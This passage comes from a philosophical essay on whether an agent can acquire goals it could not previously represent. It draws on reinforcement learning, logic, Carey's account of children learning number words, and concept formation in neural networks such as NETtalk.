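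Bickhard (1993), in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, goes further and describes goal-directed control that does not start from representations. A device might interact with its surroundings and always end up in one of two internal states, A or B. Its final state sorts surroundings into those that lead to A and those that lead to B. An observer might notice that the surroundings leading to A are all brightly lit, but the device represents nothing about light. In Bickhard's view, simple goals come before representations, which first appear when a system with a goal uses differences between such states to choose between strategies and can detect when the chosen strategy has failed.

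Premise 1 can survive this with a small change. In place of "represent", the defender can write "detect". The device has only four possible rules for when to stop: at A, at B, at either or at neither. The world may contain endless kinds of surroundings, but the device cannot seek anything finer than the difference between A and B. Its detectors limit its goals just as the block learner's primitives do. (Bickhard also thinks that a system can build itself new internal organisation by trial and error, which is a challenge to premise 2.)

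### Behaviour shaped by reward

Training can also make behaviour look purposeful even when the learner has no explicit representation of the purpose. Suppose an engineer gives the block learner a reward of 1 whenever it puts a red block on a blue one, without telling it what the reward is for. The quickest way to get the reward is to slide a blue block to the middle of the table and put a red block on top.

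One common method for such a learner is Q-learning. For each situation s and action a, the learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow. After each action it corrects the estimate using the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at 0, and suppose that the learner corrects each error in full.

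On the first attempt, sliding the blue block brings no reward and leads to a situation where every estimate is still 0, so the estimate for sliding stays at 0. Putting the red block on top brings a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, so the estimate for that action rises to 1. On the second attempt, sliding the blue block still brings no reward, but the error is now 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the estimate for sliding rises to 0.9. From then on, the learner will slide the blue block because of the reward that comes later. It has estimates for actions, but no statement that some red block should be on a blue one.

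Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that such a learner does have a goal, because it came to act as it does through a process that was sensitive to how its actions led to later rewards. Butlin contrasts DQN, a program that used Q-learning to play Atari video games, with AlexNet, which learned to label photographs. After each photograph AlexNet received the correct label, and its answer had no effect on which photograph came next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Some programs that have goals on this account represent even less than DQN does. One method only averages the total reward that has followed each action in each situation, without representing which situation the action leads to.

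If Butlin is right, an agent can have a goal without representing it, and premise 1 looks false. The best answer comes from Butlin's qualification that the account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Premise 1 is about adopting a goal, and the block learner has not adopted one; the engineer chose what to reward and built the test. Colas and colleagues note that in traditional reinforcement learning the agent receives rewards but has no access to the function that computes them.

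Other accounts of desire also give representation a role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a very simple theory on which to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. This implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. The usual fix is that she must be disposed to do whatever she believes will make her stutter, so she needs a belief about stuttering. Even on the theory closest to reinforcement learning, defended by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning from reward. In *Talks to Teachers*, James similarly limits his own claim to acts of will in the narrow sense, which need a distinct idea of the act beforehand, while instincts and habits do not.

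This answer limits the argument to goals that an agent represents or can test for itself. Suppose the engineer rewards the learner for putting the heaviest block at the bottom, and the heaviest block happens to be the only blue one. The learner will come to put the blue block at the bottom. One could say that its behaviour now serves an end it cannot state, which is to have the heaviest block at the bottom. But if the engineer paints that block red and a light one blue, the learner will put the light block at the bottom until further rewards correct it. The learner has picked up a habit of choosing by colour, which the engineer trained in order to get the heaviest block to the bottom.

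### When the goal comes before the categories

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that an agent's goals develop together with its way of dividing the world into possible situations. Premise 1 may suggest instead that the agent divides the world first and then picks a situation to aim for. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under a concept because the things serve the same purpose. For example, someone who wants water may treat quite different objects as cups because she could drink from any of them.

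Molinaro and Collins's main example is a walk to a park by one of six routes. If you only want to reach the park, you can treat all six as the same. If you also want coffee on the way, you need to separate the routes that pass the café from those that do not. They describe a study that gives some experimental support for this. People lay in a brain scanner and imagined using various objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Their brain activity reflected how useful an object was for the current goal, as well as which object it was.

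In the mathematical version, an experience is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A goal is a ranking of probability distributions, each of which gives the likelihood of every experience. Distributions that a goal ranks equally belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek for "end", so the agent's categories come from its goal. Amir and colleagues also give a procedure for producing a new goal from an agent's current one.

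This is less of a threat to premise 1 than it seems. The premise requires only that the agent represent success by the time it adopts the goal, so the goal and the representation can arrive together. The theory also assumes fixed sets of possible observations and actions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two levers and either wins or loses. Each turn can go in four ways, so three turns can go in 4³ = 64 ways. An agent that cares only about the number of wins will group these 64 experiences differently from one that also likes the left-hand lever, but neither goal adds a new experience to the set.

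The procedure for producing new goals also works with fixed material. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts, wants to succeed in all of them, and can change its behaviour only a little at a time. The procedure mixes the agent's current behaviour with its goal, as far as the limit on change allows, to produce an intermediate goal, which might be to succeed in 30 per cent of attempts. A fixed rule produces this new goal from the old goal, the agent's current behaviour and two numerical settings.

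The defender should not claim too much from this, because the theorist's list of possible goals may be longer than the agent's. There are infinitely many ways to distribute probability over even 64 experiences, and there are more ways to rank those distributions than there are finite statements in any language. So most rankings count as goals mathematically, but an agent limited to finite statements could never state them. If such an agent came to have one of these preferences, a theorist could say that the goal had been in the space all along, even though the agent could not have represented it earlier. The procedure avoids this problem because it stores a goal as something like an ordered list of desired features, but the general theory does not say how an agent must store its goals.

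### Three senses of "new"

Premise 4 sets a very high standard for newness. By that standard, nobody has written a new poem in English for centuries, because every poem is a string of letters and spaces that somebody could have written down before. That is true in one sense of "new", but people normally mean something else when they call a poem new. At least three senses of "new" matter for goals.

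A goal is new in expression if the agent could not have stated it by combining its earlier primitives. For example, the goal of putting the heaviest block at the bottom would be new in expression for a block learner that had just acquired HEAVY from a set of scales.

A goal is new in reach if the agent could have stated it in principle, but it was beyond the agent's memory, time or search. Suppose the block learner has ten symbols and looks for goals by going through strings of them at a rate of a thousand a second. It would take about 116 days to go through the 10¹⁰ strings that are ten symbols long, many of which make no sense, and about three billion years to go through those that are twenty symbols long. A goal that takes twenty symbols to state is in the learner's closure, but the learner has almost no chance of finding it this way.

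An abbreviation can bring a goal within the learner's reach. Suppose the learner adds CAP, its short name for "red and on a blue block", and this shortens a goal from twenty symbols to ten. The learner now has eleven symbols to choose from and can try every string of ten in about 300 days.

A goal is new in motivation if the agent could already state it but had never sought it for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to succeed, and wants this for its own sake. He was certainly not born with this desire, and he could easily have understood what a Blue Jackets win was years before he began to care.

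Some changes in what people value are smaller than this. According to Molinaro and Collins, people can immediately treat a neutral, unfamiliar outcome as a reward, and learn from it, if it fits a goal they have at the time. Someone who learns that a purple star on a screen means she has succeeded may be pleased to see purple stars for the rest of the afternoon, but the star matters to her because of the goal she already had. Ben's case is different, and the section "Whether a new final end can be the agent's own work" discusses how much of such a change can be his own doing.

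Premise 4 is true if "new" means new in expression, since a goal that the agent could already state cannot be new in that sense. It is false under the other two meanings, because a goal can be in the agent's closure for years before the agent finds it, and the agent can know about it for years more before wanting it for its own sake. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that no agent adopts a goal that is new in expression, and even that conclusion depends on premise 2.

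### As many red blocks as blue

The narrower conclusion rules out more goals than it may seem to. The block learner cannot have the goal of putting the heaviest block at the bottom, because it cannot detect weight. But it also cannot have some goals that concern only things it can detect.

Suppose the learner has a box of spare blocks, all red or blue, and can move blocks between the box and the table. Can it adopt the goal of having as many red blocks on the table as blue ones? It can certainly aim for two of each. "There are exactly two red blocks" is

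∃x ∃y (x ≠ y ∧ RED(x) ∧ RED(y) ∧ ∀z (¬RED(z) ∨ z = x ∨ z = y)),

where ∀ means "for all", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The learner can say the same about blue blocks and join the two statements with "and". It can do this for three of each, or for thirty. But the general goal needs a single statement that is true whenever the numbers are equal, however many blocks there are, and false whenever they are not. No such statement exists in the learner's closure.

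The proof depends on how deeply a statement nests its quantifiers, the words "all" and "some". The statement above nests them three deep, because ∀z falls inside ∃y, which falls inside ∃x. For any number q, there could be one table with q red blocks and q blue ones, and another with q red blocks and q + 1 blue ones, where no block rests on another. No statement that nests its quantifiers q deep is true of one table and false of the other.

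Logicians show this with a two-player game called an Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game. In each round, the first player picks a block from either table, and the second player answers with a block of the same colour from the other table. The second player must answer a block already in the game with the block it was matched with, and a fresh block with another fresh one. Each round corresponds to one level of nesting, because each quantifier brings one more block into consideration. If the second player can always last for q rounds, no statement with q levels can separate the tables.

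She can always do it. Before any of the q rounds, the players have matched at most q − 1 pairs of blocks. Both tables have at least q blocks of each colour, so she can pick an unmatched block of the right colour. Any choice she makes preserves the relation ON, because no block is on another.

With q = 2, for example, one table has two blue blocks and the other has three. The learner can tell them apart with the statement "there are at least three blue blocks", but this requires three nested quantifiers.

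Now suppose the learner did have a statement that meant "there are as many red blocks as blue" for any number of blocks. Its quantifiers would be nested to some finite depth q. It would have to be true of a table with q red blocks and q blue ones, and false of a table with q red blocks and q + 1 blue ones. But no statement of depth q can distinguish these two tables. A longer statement fails too, because its depth is also finite, so it can't distinguish a large enough pair of such tables.

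Unlike the two stacks in the weight case, which can look exactly alike to the learner, the two tables here look different because one has an extra blue block. For any particular pair of tables, the learner can find a statement that separates them, but it has no single statement that works for every pair. If the learner acquired the general goal, that goal would be new in expression, although it is only about the colours and numbers of blocks.

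The learner can come close to the goal of equal numbers by pairing the blocks. It can aim to have each red block resting on exactly one blue block, and each blue block with exactly one red block on top. This goal is in the learner's closure, and whenever the learner achieves it, the numbers are equal, however many blocks there are. But it is a different goal, because the numbers are also equal when three red blocks and three blue ones lie unpaired on the table.

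A limit on the number of blocks changes the result. If there are never more than ten on the table, and all of them are red or blue, then equal numbers can come about in only six ways: none of each, one of each, and so on up to five of each. Write Rₙ for "there are exactly n red blocks" and Bₙ for "there are exactly n blue blocks". The goal is then

(R₀ ∧ B₀) ∨ (R₁ ∧ B₁) ∨ (R₂ ∧ B₂) ∨ (R₃ ∧ B₃) ∨ (R₄ ∧ B₄) ∨ (R₅ ∧ B₅).

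This goal is in the learner's closure, so it cannot be new in expression, but it could still be new in reach. With a limit of a hundred blocks, there are 51 cases. To state the last case, the learner has to say that fifty red blocks are all different from one another, which takes 1,225 clauses of the form x ≠ y, too many for a learner with a small memory.

With ten blocks or fewer, a learner with the six-case goal will behave exactly like one with the general goal. To tell them apart, somebody has to put out six red blocks and six blue ones. A learner with the general goal will leave all twelve alone, while one with the six-case goal will start putting blocks back in the box.

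## Carey's reply: symbols learned before their meanings

The block learner cannot state the goal of having as many red blocks as blue ones, but any schoolchild can. Children may start out with better means of representation, or they may acquire them as they grow. Carey (2004) holds that learning sometimes creates new, more powerful means of representation. On her account, a child first memorises the number words as a string of meaningless sounds, and the words get their meanings over the next year or two. She calls this process bootstrapping. The term refers to the impossible feat of lifting oneself off the ground by one's own bootstraps, and she keeps it partly because many people have argued that this sort of learning is impossible too.

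Carey, in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, denies Fodor's premises that all learning is hypothesis testing and that new concepts must be logical constructions from old ones. If she is right about the construction of concepts, premise 2 of the argument about goals is also false, since it says that a learner composes whatever it represents from means it already has. She accepts Fodor's claim that most word-sized concepts have no parts. This helps her case, because if nobody can build DOG out of simpler concepts, a child who acquires it can think thoughts she could not have composed before.

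### What children can represent before they count

According to Carey, infants have two systems that carry some information about number. One keeps track of small sets. A baby who sees three crackers holds three symbols in working memory, one for each cracker, but has no symbol for three. The baby can compare two such sets by matching their members one to one, and adds a symbol when another cracker appears. In infancy, the system holds at most three things.

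The other system represents approximate amounts, and many animals have it too. How well it distinguishes two amounts depends on their ratio, so ten dots are easy to tell from twenty, but ten and eleven look the same. It cannot represent exactly one, so it cannot represent one more.

By the age of two, children also understand some of the grammar of quantity, such as "a", "some", "all" and the plural. Some languages have special forms for two or three things, but the forms stop there. None of these resources can represent exactly seven, because the system for small sets can't hold that many items, the approximate system confuses seven with eight, and no grammar has a form for seven.

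### From reciting to counting

Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite the first few number words while pointing at things one at a time. According to Carey, "one, two, three" means no more to them then than "a, b, c" would if they recited letters while pointing. They have learned an order and a routine without forming any hypothesis. The words are placeholders, which are related to one another but do not yet stand for numbers.

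Psychologists test which number words a child understands with a task that Karen Wynn made standard. The experimenter puts out a pile of toys and asks the child for a certain number of them. A young two-year-old hands over one toy when asked for one, and some larger handful when asked for two, three or five. Seven to nine months later she can also give two, but still treats "three" and "five" as meaning something like "some". After that she learns "three", and then usually "four". Throughout this period, from about age two to three and a half, she can recite more number words than she understands. Tests that make different demands on her, such as estimating how many things are in a picture, put her at the same stage.

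Carey and her colleague Mathieu Le Corre propose that children learn the first few number words by matching sets to models stored in long-term memory. For "two", the child stores a model of a set of two things and applies the word to any set she can match with it one to one. This requires only the system for small sets and the ability to compare them, both of which infants have.

The child next connects the memorised list to the first few meanings. If she understands "three", she can count three toys and notice that the last word she says is the one she already uses for that many. The same thing happens with one toy and with two. She lines up the words, in their order, with the sets, each of which has one more object than the last, and concludes that the next word in the list goes with one more object. This gives her meanings for "five", "six" and "seven" as well, so when somebody asks her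 for seven toys, she counts them out.

In Carey's view, SEVEN is then a new primitive concept, not one the child defined in terms of concepts she had as an infant. It gets its meaning partly from the word's place in the count list and from the counting routine. People without a count list, such as the Pirahã of Amazonia, and deaf people who have had to invent their own signs, show no evidence of representing large numbers exactly.

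Alex, an African grey parrot who worked with Carey and Irene Pepperberg, drew a similar conclusion. He had a vocabulary of more than 200 words and could say how many things were in a set of up to six. He had learned the number words out of order: "three" and "four" first, then "two" and "five", then "one" and "six". He had also learned to name plastic numerals from 1 to 6. Pepperberg spent about a year teaching him the names of the numerals 7 and 8, without giving him any reason to think they had to do with quantity. Then, in a few hours, she taught him that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8.

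When first shown seven objects and asked how many there were, Alex said "seven". The first time he saw eight, he said "seven" and immediately corrected himself. He also got 11 out of 12 questions right when asked to name the colour of the set of seven or eight blocks. What he had learned was consistent with "seven" meaning any number above six. Nobody had told him whether a set of seven went with the word, so he could not have confirmed a hypothesis about it. Alex was one bird with thirty years of training, but his case shows that a learner can extend number words in this way without a count list or much logic.

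### What a child who can count still does not know

In her early writings, Carey said that the step children take at about four gives them their first representations of integers. She now limits that step to the number words in their count list, so she does not claim that a child who can count out seven toys understands whole numbers in general. Children take about six more months to connect those words with approximate amounts, and they realise later still that there is no highest number.

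Other experiments raise doubts about whether children take the step at all. Kathryn Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) tested 84 children who could already count out sets on request. Many did not know which of two number words in their own count list stood for the larger number, or that the numbers for neighbouring words differ by one. They did better with small numbers like 5 than with larger ones like 25, even if they could count past 30. Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2017) tested 100 children between four and seven and found that they did not apply "one more" to every number word they knew, or think that every number has another after it, until about the age of five and a half or six.

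If children learned to count out sets by concluding that each number word means one more than the word before it, they should know this about every word in their count list as soon as they can count out sets. They don't, so they probably master counting as a procedure first and gradually learn what it implies about the words' meanings. This delay is a problem for Carey's account of how the words get their meanings, but not for the idea that children learn the words first, since it makes the gap between learning the words and learning their meanings about two years longer.

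### Objections to the number case

Lance Rips and colleagues argued that Carey's induction does not single out the natural numbers. A child who learns that "the next word means one more object" can get from each word in her list to the next, but she hasn't learned what happens after the last word. The words might start again, as the hours do on a clock. In a system of ten words that start again, the word for three things would also be the word for thirteen. If a child has only counted up to ten things, her evidence fits this system and the usual one equally well.

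Carey accepts that neither the child's conclusion nor Alex's follows from the evidence, but replies that every theory of learning has this problem. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that all the emeralds anyone has seen fit the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", meaning green if somebody examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. A psychologist has to explain why people never consider this hypothesis, not prove them right. Carey thinks children reach the right conclusion about counting because they are lining up just two short series and have few ways to do it. This seems a fair answer about the words up to ten. But it does not answer Rips's main point, because a child who has worked out only those words has not yet settled what comes after ten.

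Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) showed that a learner could learn the number words up to ten without new primitives. Their computer program searches for rules written in a fixed language with fifteen primitives. These include tests for sets of exactly one, two, three and four, an operation that removes a member from a set, and another that gives the next word in the count list. The program receives sets of up to ten things, each paired with the right word, in about the proportions parents use the words. It favours short rules and penalises rules that apply themselves to their own results.

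The program first learns separate rules for "one", "two" and "three", and sometimes "four", in the same order as children do. After considering more than 11,000 candidates, it finds a single rule for all ten number words. Given three cups, the rule removes one and applies itself again to the rest, until only one cup is left. The word for that is "one". The rule then moves forward one word in the counting list for each cup it removed, to "two" and then to "three". The program's primitives could express this rule from the start, so learning it adds nothing to the program's expressive power.

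Carey agrees that somebody could learn to count like this but doubts that children do. Nobody has shown that three-year-olds can build definitions with so much logic. The program also doesn't explain how a child would know to search only these fifteen primitives, when adding everything else she knows about quantity would make the search enormous. In the program, knowing "one" does not help with learning "two", and the program could in principle find the general rule before any of the others. In Carey's account, learning the later words depends on knowing the earlier ones. She adds that the program cannot explain Alex, who had no list to take the next word from and never heard "seven" together with seven things until the test.

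Some critics think Carey's account assumes what it is meant to explain. It seems a child must already have the concept ONE MORE to match "the next word" with "one more object". Jacob Beck argues in *Can Bootstrapping Explain Concept Learning?* (2017) that bootstrapping can still explain learning, because a mind can obey a constraint without representing it. The infant's system for small sets adds one symbol for each new cracker, although it has no symbol for "one more". When the child lines up her words with small sets, the empty words become subject to the same constraint and so acquire a new role in her thinking. Carey similarly writes that the child creates symbols for information "that previously existed only as constraints on computations".

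Rule and Piantadosi find Carey's account incomplete because she does not specify which analogies a child can draw. If she did, a critic could call the full list of possible analogies a hypothesis space and say that the child had picked one. But a list that a theorist could write down differs from a list of candidates that the child could frame, and the dispute between Carey and Rey is largely about this difference.

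Rey distinguishes possessing a concept from manifesting it. A person manifests a concept if she can think with it now, and possesses it if she could come to manifest it. Rey accepts that children may learn to manifest their number concepts, even by bootstrapping, but denies that they gain any concept they did not already possess.

Carey answers that this sense of possession is empty. Some people end up thinking about quarks and democracy, so by Rey's definition they possessed QUARK and DEMOCRACY at birth, and even the most extreme opponent of innate ideas would agree. Her example is the indigo bunting, which migrates by the stars. A nestling learns which way is north by watching the point in the night sky that the stars turn around. When Steven Emlen used a planetarium to make the sky turn around a different point, the birds later treated that point as north. So a bunting can learn to treat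 any of a great many points as north, but it does not represent them all and choose between them. Rule and Piantadosi question whether the bird acquires a concept, since it may use what it learns only for steering. It is still a good example of a learner that reaches one of many possible results without considering them as candidates.

Rey's more substantial claim is that expressive power depends on what a learner could define, not on what she has thought of so far. The closure works this way for the block learner, which can state many goals it has never considered. Carey agrees, as long as the definitions use only concepts and logic that the learner can actually use. She would stop claiming that counting adds to infants' expressive power if they turned out to have enough logic to define the whole numbers. How much logic infants have is unknown, but she guesses that it is mostly built into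 the way they process information and that they cannot use it to put definitions together.

### New concepts without definitions

Numbers are an awkward example for Carey because logicians can define them. ZEBRA is much harder to define. Margolis and Laurence think a child acquires it as described earlier for DOG, by connecting a new symbol to the animal's appearance and to a hidden nature that she assumes all zebras share. A horse in bad light may also make her think "zebra", but she would change her mind if she learned it had the wrong insides. So her mistakes about horses depend on the link between the symbol and zebras, but not the other way round. On Fodor's own theory of meaning, this one-way dependence is what makes the symbol mean zebra.

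Laurence and Margolis cite evidence that young children think about animals in this way. Gelman and Wellman (1991) asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine a dog losing either its blood and bones or its fur. For things like dogs, the children were more likely to say that losing the insides changed what the thing was or what it could do, but they thought neither change mattered much for things like jars.

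Fodor objected that the child learns a theory about zebras and merely acquires the concept as a side effect. He pointed out that the ancient Greeks could think about stars even though they believed that stars were holes in the fabric of the heavens, and it would be strange to say that they learned the concept STAR from that theory. Margolis and Laurence reply that Fodor needs to show that nobody can ever learn a concept in this way, and a few odd cases cannot show that, any more than penguins show that birds cannot fly. The child in the zebra example ends up with a symbol for zebras because she watches them and remembers their stripes.

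ZEBRA does not seem to have been in the child's closure before she came across a zebra. Carey describes such a concept as roughly "same kind as that", which looks like a combination of old concepts, but "that" could not refer to a zebra until the child had come across one. She could have put together STRIPED HORSE, but this is a different concept, since it applies to a horse painted with stripes. Margolis and Laurence borrow a comparison from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who likened the mind to a typewriter that can produce endless English sentences but never a letter of Hebrew. If they are right, the mind can acquire new basic concepts, which would be like adding keys to the typewriter.

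Weiskopf, in *The origins of concepts*, describes another way to add a symbol, called coining. A child who watches her father shave may think of razors as "the kind of thing Daddy uses on his face every morning". If she decides this kind of thing is worth tracking, she can introduce a new symbol, RAZOR, for whatever fits the description. After that she no longer needs the description. If her father grows a beard, nothing fits it any more, but RAZOR still means razors. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of someone who coins SANDWICH from "the thing I had for lunch" and can still think about sandwiches after a lunch of pizza.

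Words seem to encourage children to do this. In an experiment by Fei Xu, nine-month-old infants saw a toy duck and a ball come out from behind a screen one at a time. When the screen dropped to reveal only one object, they showed surprise if they had heard a different word for each toy, but not if they had heard the same word for both. Two different tones did not have this effect. Still, *Language and mechanisms of concept learning* (2011), a commentary on Carey's theory, argues that bootstrapping does not depend on language. In *Beyond the building blocks model*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) add that bootstrapping is not a single process, and that people can also learn new primitives without it.

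Coining a symbol increases a learner's expressive power if one measures it by the properties she can represent directly, as Weiskopf does. It may not if one counts only the things she can pick out, because the child could already pick out razors before she had RAZOR. A critic could therefore object that the new symbol only repackages what she had, which is true of CAP, the block learner's short name for "red and on a blue block". Weiskopf replies that being a razor and being what Daddy uses on his face are different properties, even if the same things have both. The critic could suggest a more durable description, such as "the kind of thing Daddy used this morning", which will still pick out razors whatever he does tomorrow. But using that description still involves thinking about Daddy, while RAZOR lets the child think about razors without thinking about him.

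### Aiming at seven before knowing what it is

These mechanisms produce new goals as well as new thoughts. A child who has just seen her first zebra may want to feed one. She could not have stated this goal the day before, so it is new in expression.

It is harder to say what is new when a child tries to get seven of something. Suppose a two-and-a-half-year-old can recite the number words up to ten, and her mother asks her to fetch seven spoons. The child knows that "seven" comes after "six" and has to do with collections of things, but she has no idea how many it is. She can still try to fetch however many spoons people call "seven". This is a placeholder goal, whose main term has no meaning for her yet beyond being a word that other people use.

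She has to rely on her mother to tell whether she has met this goal. She can bring a handful of spoons and see whether her mother is satisfied, as the block learner could watch for its teacher's smile. The goal may also help her learn, because it gives her a reason to watch what other people do when they fetch seven of something, and to notice that they count. Once she can count, she has a test of her own. If her mother then mistakes six spoons for seven, the child can tell her that one is missing, whereas a child with only the placeholder goal would think she had succeeded.

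Carey's theory does not require this motive. A child might memorise the number words as a rhyme, and Alex learned his last two without anyone asking him for seven or eight things. None of the counting experiments described above tested whether children learn a number word faster when they are trying to get that many of something.

The placeholder goal is not new in expression, because the child built it from concepts she already had and the sound of a word. Her later goal of having exactly seven spoons is different, and whether it is new in expression depends on the logic she started with. The block learner can state that there are exactly seven blocks, using seven variables, 21 clauses of the form x ≠ y, and a clause saying there is no eighth. A child with the same resources would have had the spoon goal in her closure from the start. It would be new only in reach, because she could not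 have held such a long statement in mind, whereas counting lets her express the same thing with one word and a routine.

Some researchers use "bootstrapping" for this weaker kind of progress. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) describes a learner that stores and reuses parts of its earlier solutions to reach concepts that would otherwise be too complicated for its limited resources. The concepts it learns depend on the order in which it sees the evidence, because that order affects what it has stored when it reaches a harder problem.

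If Carey is right in guessing that infants cannot use their logic to build definitions, then the goal of having exactly seven spoons is new in expression for a child who learns to count. This is difficult to test. Adults without a count list do not represent seven exactly, but we would expect the same of people who could state the 21 clauses in principle but could not keep track of them. The seven to nine months between understanding "one" and understanding "two" may be better evidence, since "exactly two" takes only one such clause. But the delay could come from difficulty working out what other people mean by "two" rather than from lacking the concept.

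The verdict is clearer for a learner whose logic we know. Suppose an engineer gives the block learner a list of ten number words and a routine for counting with them. It can now try to get as many red blocks as blue by counting both colours and comparing the last words, but only up to ten of each, and it could already state that goal case by case. If the engineer adds a rule that always produces another word, the learner can aim for equal numbers however many blocks there are. That goal is new in expression, because no statement in the learner's old closure is equivalent to it. Children seem to understand that the numbers never run out at about six, so they would make the corresponding gain then, and not when they first count out seven toys. (They would gain nothing in expression if they could already carry out any computation whatever, a possibility that the section "The reply from universal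 computation and degrees of possession" examines.)

The child could represent exactly seven by the time she adopted it as a goal, so her case fits the argument about goals in the same weak sense as the case of James's baby, who could try to sneeze only after she had sneezed. But trying to get seven may have helped the child understand it. If so, an earlier goal helped her form the concept she needed for a later one. Something similar may happen when an adult aspires to a value she does not yet grasp.

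## The reply from representation learning in neural networks

In Carey's account, other people teach a child new symbols, the number words, before she knows what they mean. A neural network can form internal features that nobody taught it in any form. If these features are new representations, premise 2 of the argument about goals is false of networks too.

### How a network forms a feature

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by the weight on that connection and adds up the results. It then turns the total, E, into an activity s between 0 and 1, often with the formula

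s = 1 / (1 + e^(−E)).

Suppose an engineer gives the block learner a gripper that measures how much force it takes to lift a block. She also adds a single unit that receives, for each stack of two blocks, the reading x₁ from the top block and x₂ from the bottom one. The unit has to predict whether the stack will fall when somebody bumps the table, with 1 for a fall and 0 for no fall. Stacks fall if the top block is heavier. The engineer never mentions weight, and the only feedback she gives the unit after each bump is whether the stack fell.

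The weights start at small random values, say 0.2 and 0.1. A stack with readings of 3 and 1 gives E = 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7 and an activity of 0.67. A stack with readings of 1 and 3 gives 0.62. So the activity already carries a little information about which block is heavier, but it also varies with the total weight, since readings of 3 and 3 give 0.71.

After each bump, the training procedure changes each weight by

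Δwᵢ = (t − s) × s(1 − s) × xᵢ,

where t is the correct answer and s(1 − s) measures how strongly the unit responds to a small change in E. When the stack with readings of 1 and 3 stays up, t is 0, and the weights change to 0.05 and −0.34. When the stack with readings of 3 and 1 then falls, t is 1, and they change to 0.46 and −0.20. One weight is now positive and the other negative, so the readings pull the activity in opposite directions. It is 0.76 for the stack that fell and 0.46 for the one that stayed up, and further training would push these numbers towards 1 and 0.

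Larger networks have hidden units between the inputs and the outputs, and nobody supplies correct answers for these units. Back-propagation sends the errors at the output back along the connections, calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to them, and changes that unit's incoming weights to reduce the errors. The hidden units come to respond to whatever helps the network produce correct outputs.

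### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

A well-known early example is NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to turn spelling into speech sounds (*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, 1987). Given seven letters at a time, it had to output the sound of the middle one. The standard version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights, which started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3.

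Early in training, the network gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, so its output sounded like babbling. After fifty passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, it got 95 per cent of the sounds right, and it got 78 per cent right on new text from the same child. On the thousand most common English words, a network without hidden units levelled off at 82 per cent, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent.

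Sejnowski and Rosenberg then examined the hidden units. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they calculated the average activity of each of the 80 units, then grouped the pairings by how similar these averages were. The main division completely separated vowels from consonants. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several patterns, so the division depended mainly on activity across the whole layer. Three networks that started from different random weights ended with completely different weights but nearly the same groupings.

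In the answers they used to train the network, the experimenters described each sound by features such as voicing and position in the mouth. Every vowel has a height (low, medium or high) in these descriptions, and almost no consonant does. The category "vowel" was therefore implicit in the training answers, although no output unit stood for it.

### Shea's answer to Fodor's dilemma

Fodor objected to examples like this. Researchers who build such networks often say that the networks' representations are distributed, meaning that a pattern of activity across many units represents something. Fodor asked what the representations are distributed over. If they are distributed over neurons, the claim is only about how a brain carries out a psychological process, and it leaves open how anyone gets a new concept. If they are distributed over other representations, with each unit standing for some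 small feature, the pattern is a complex representation made of simpler ones. This account revives the old project of building concepts from parts, which Fodor thought had failed.

In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea replies that Fodor left out the possibility that representations are distributed over units that carry information but do not represent anything. One thing carries correlational information about another if its presence changes the probability of the other. The block learner's unit carried such information about weight before training, but it also carried information about many other things, as almost everything does. Philosophers agree that correlation is not enough for representation, but they disagree about what else it requires.

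Shea illustrates the point with a network that Laakso and Cottrell trained to classify colours. One version had 96 input units, which received twelve measurements of the light from a colour sample, each written as an eight-digit binary number. A single digit, such as the third digit of the fifth measurement, represents nothing by itself. Hidden units in many networks also represent nothing by themselves, especially before training, when their weights are arbitrary.

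Before training, NETtalk's hidden activity had no relevant grouping. After training, it had two groups of patterns, and the rest of the network used the difference between them to choose a sound. Shea argues that the two groups then represent vowels and consonants, and checks this against two theories of meaning. On Fodor's own theory, mistaken or accidental connections must depend on the right one. Activity in the vowel group also correlates with certain letter shapes, but only because it correlates with vowels, and the correlation with vowels is what helped the network get the sounds right. On Shea's theory, infotel semantics, a state represents whichever of its correlations explains why training left the system behaving as it does. This theory also implies that the groups represent vowels and consonants.

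The explanation of how these representations arose appeals to units, weights, correlations and errors. It does not show that VOWEL was a reasonable conclusion to draw from what earlier representations meant. The input units represented letters all along, but Shea holds that they only helped to cause the new representation, and that the network did not define vowels as a complicated property of strings of letters. Shea thinks Fodor assumed that any psychological explanation of a new representation must appeal to the contents of old ones. On that assumption, acquiring a representation in any other way looks like the effect of a bump on the head or a matter for neuroscience.

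Shea's main example of the difference between learning and a bump on the head is a baby who comes to recognise a man called John. Half an hour after birth, babies already tend to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. On Morton and Johnson's theory, this unlearned tendency supplies faces to a second system, which picks up the statistical regularities that allow a particular face to be recognised again. If seeing John merely triggered an innate representation of him, it would be an accident that the baby had to see John and not somebody else. On the learning account, the baby has to see John because the information about his face comes from him. Shea's account therefore deals with the problem Fodor had with DOORKNOB.

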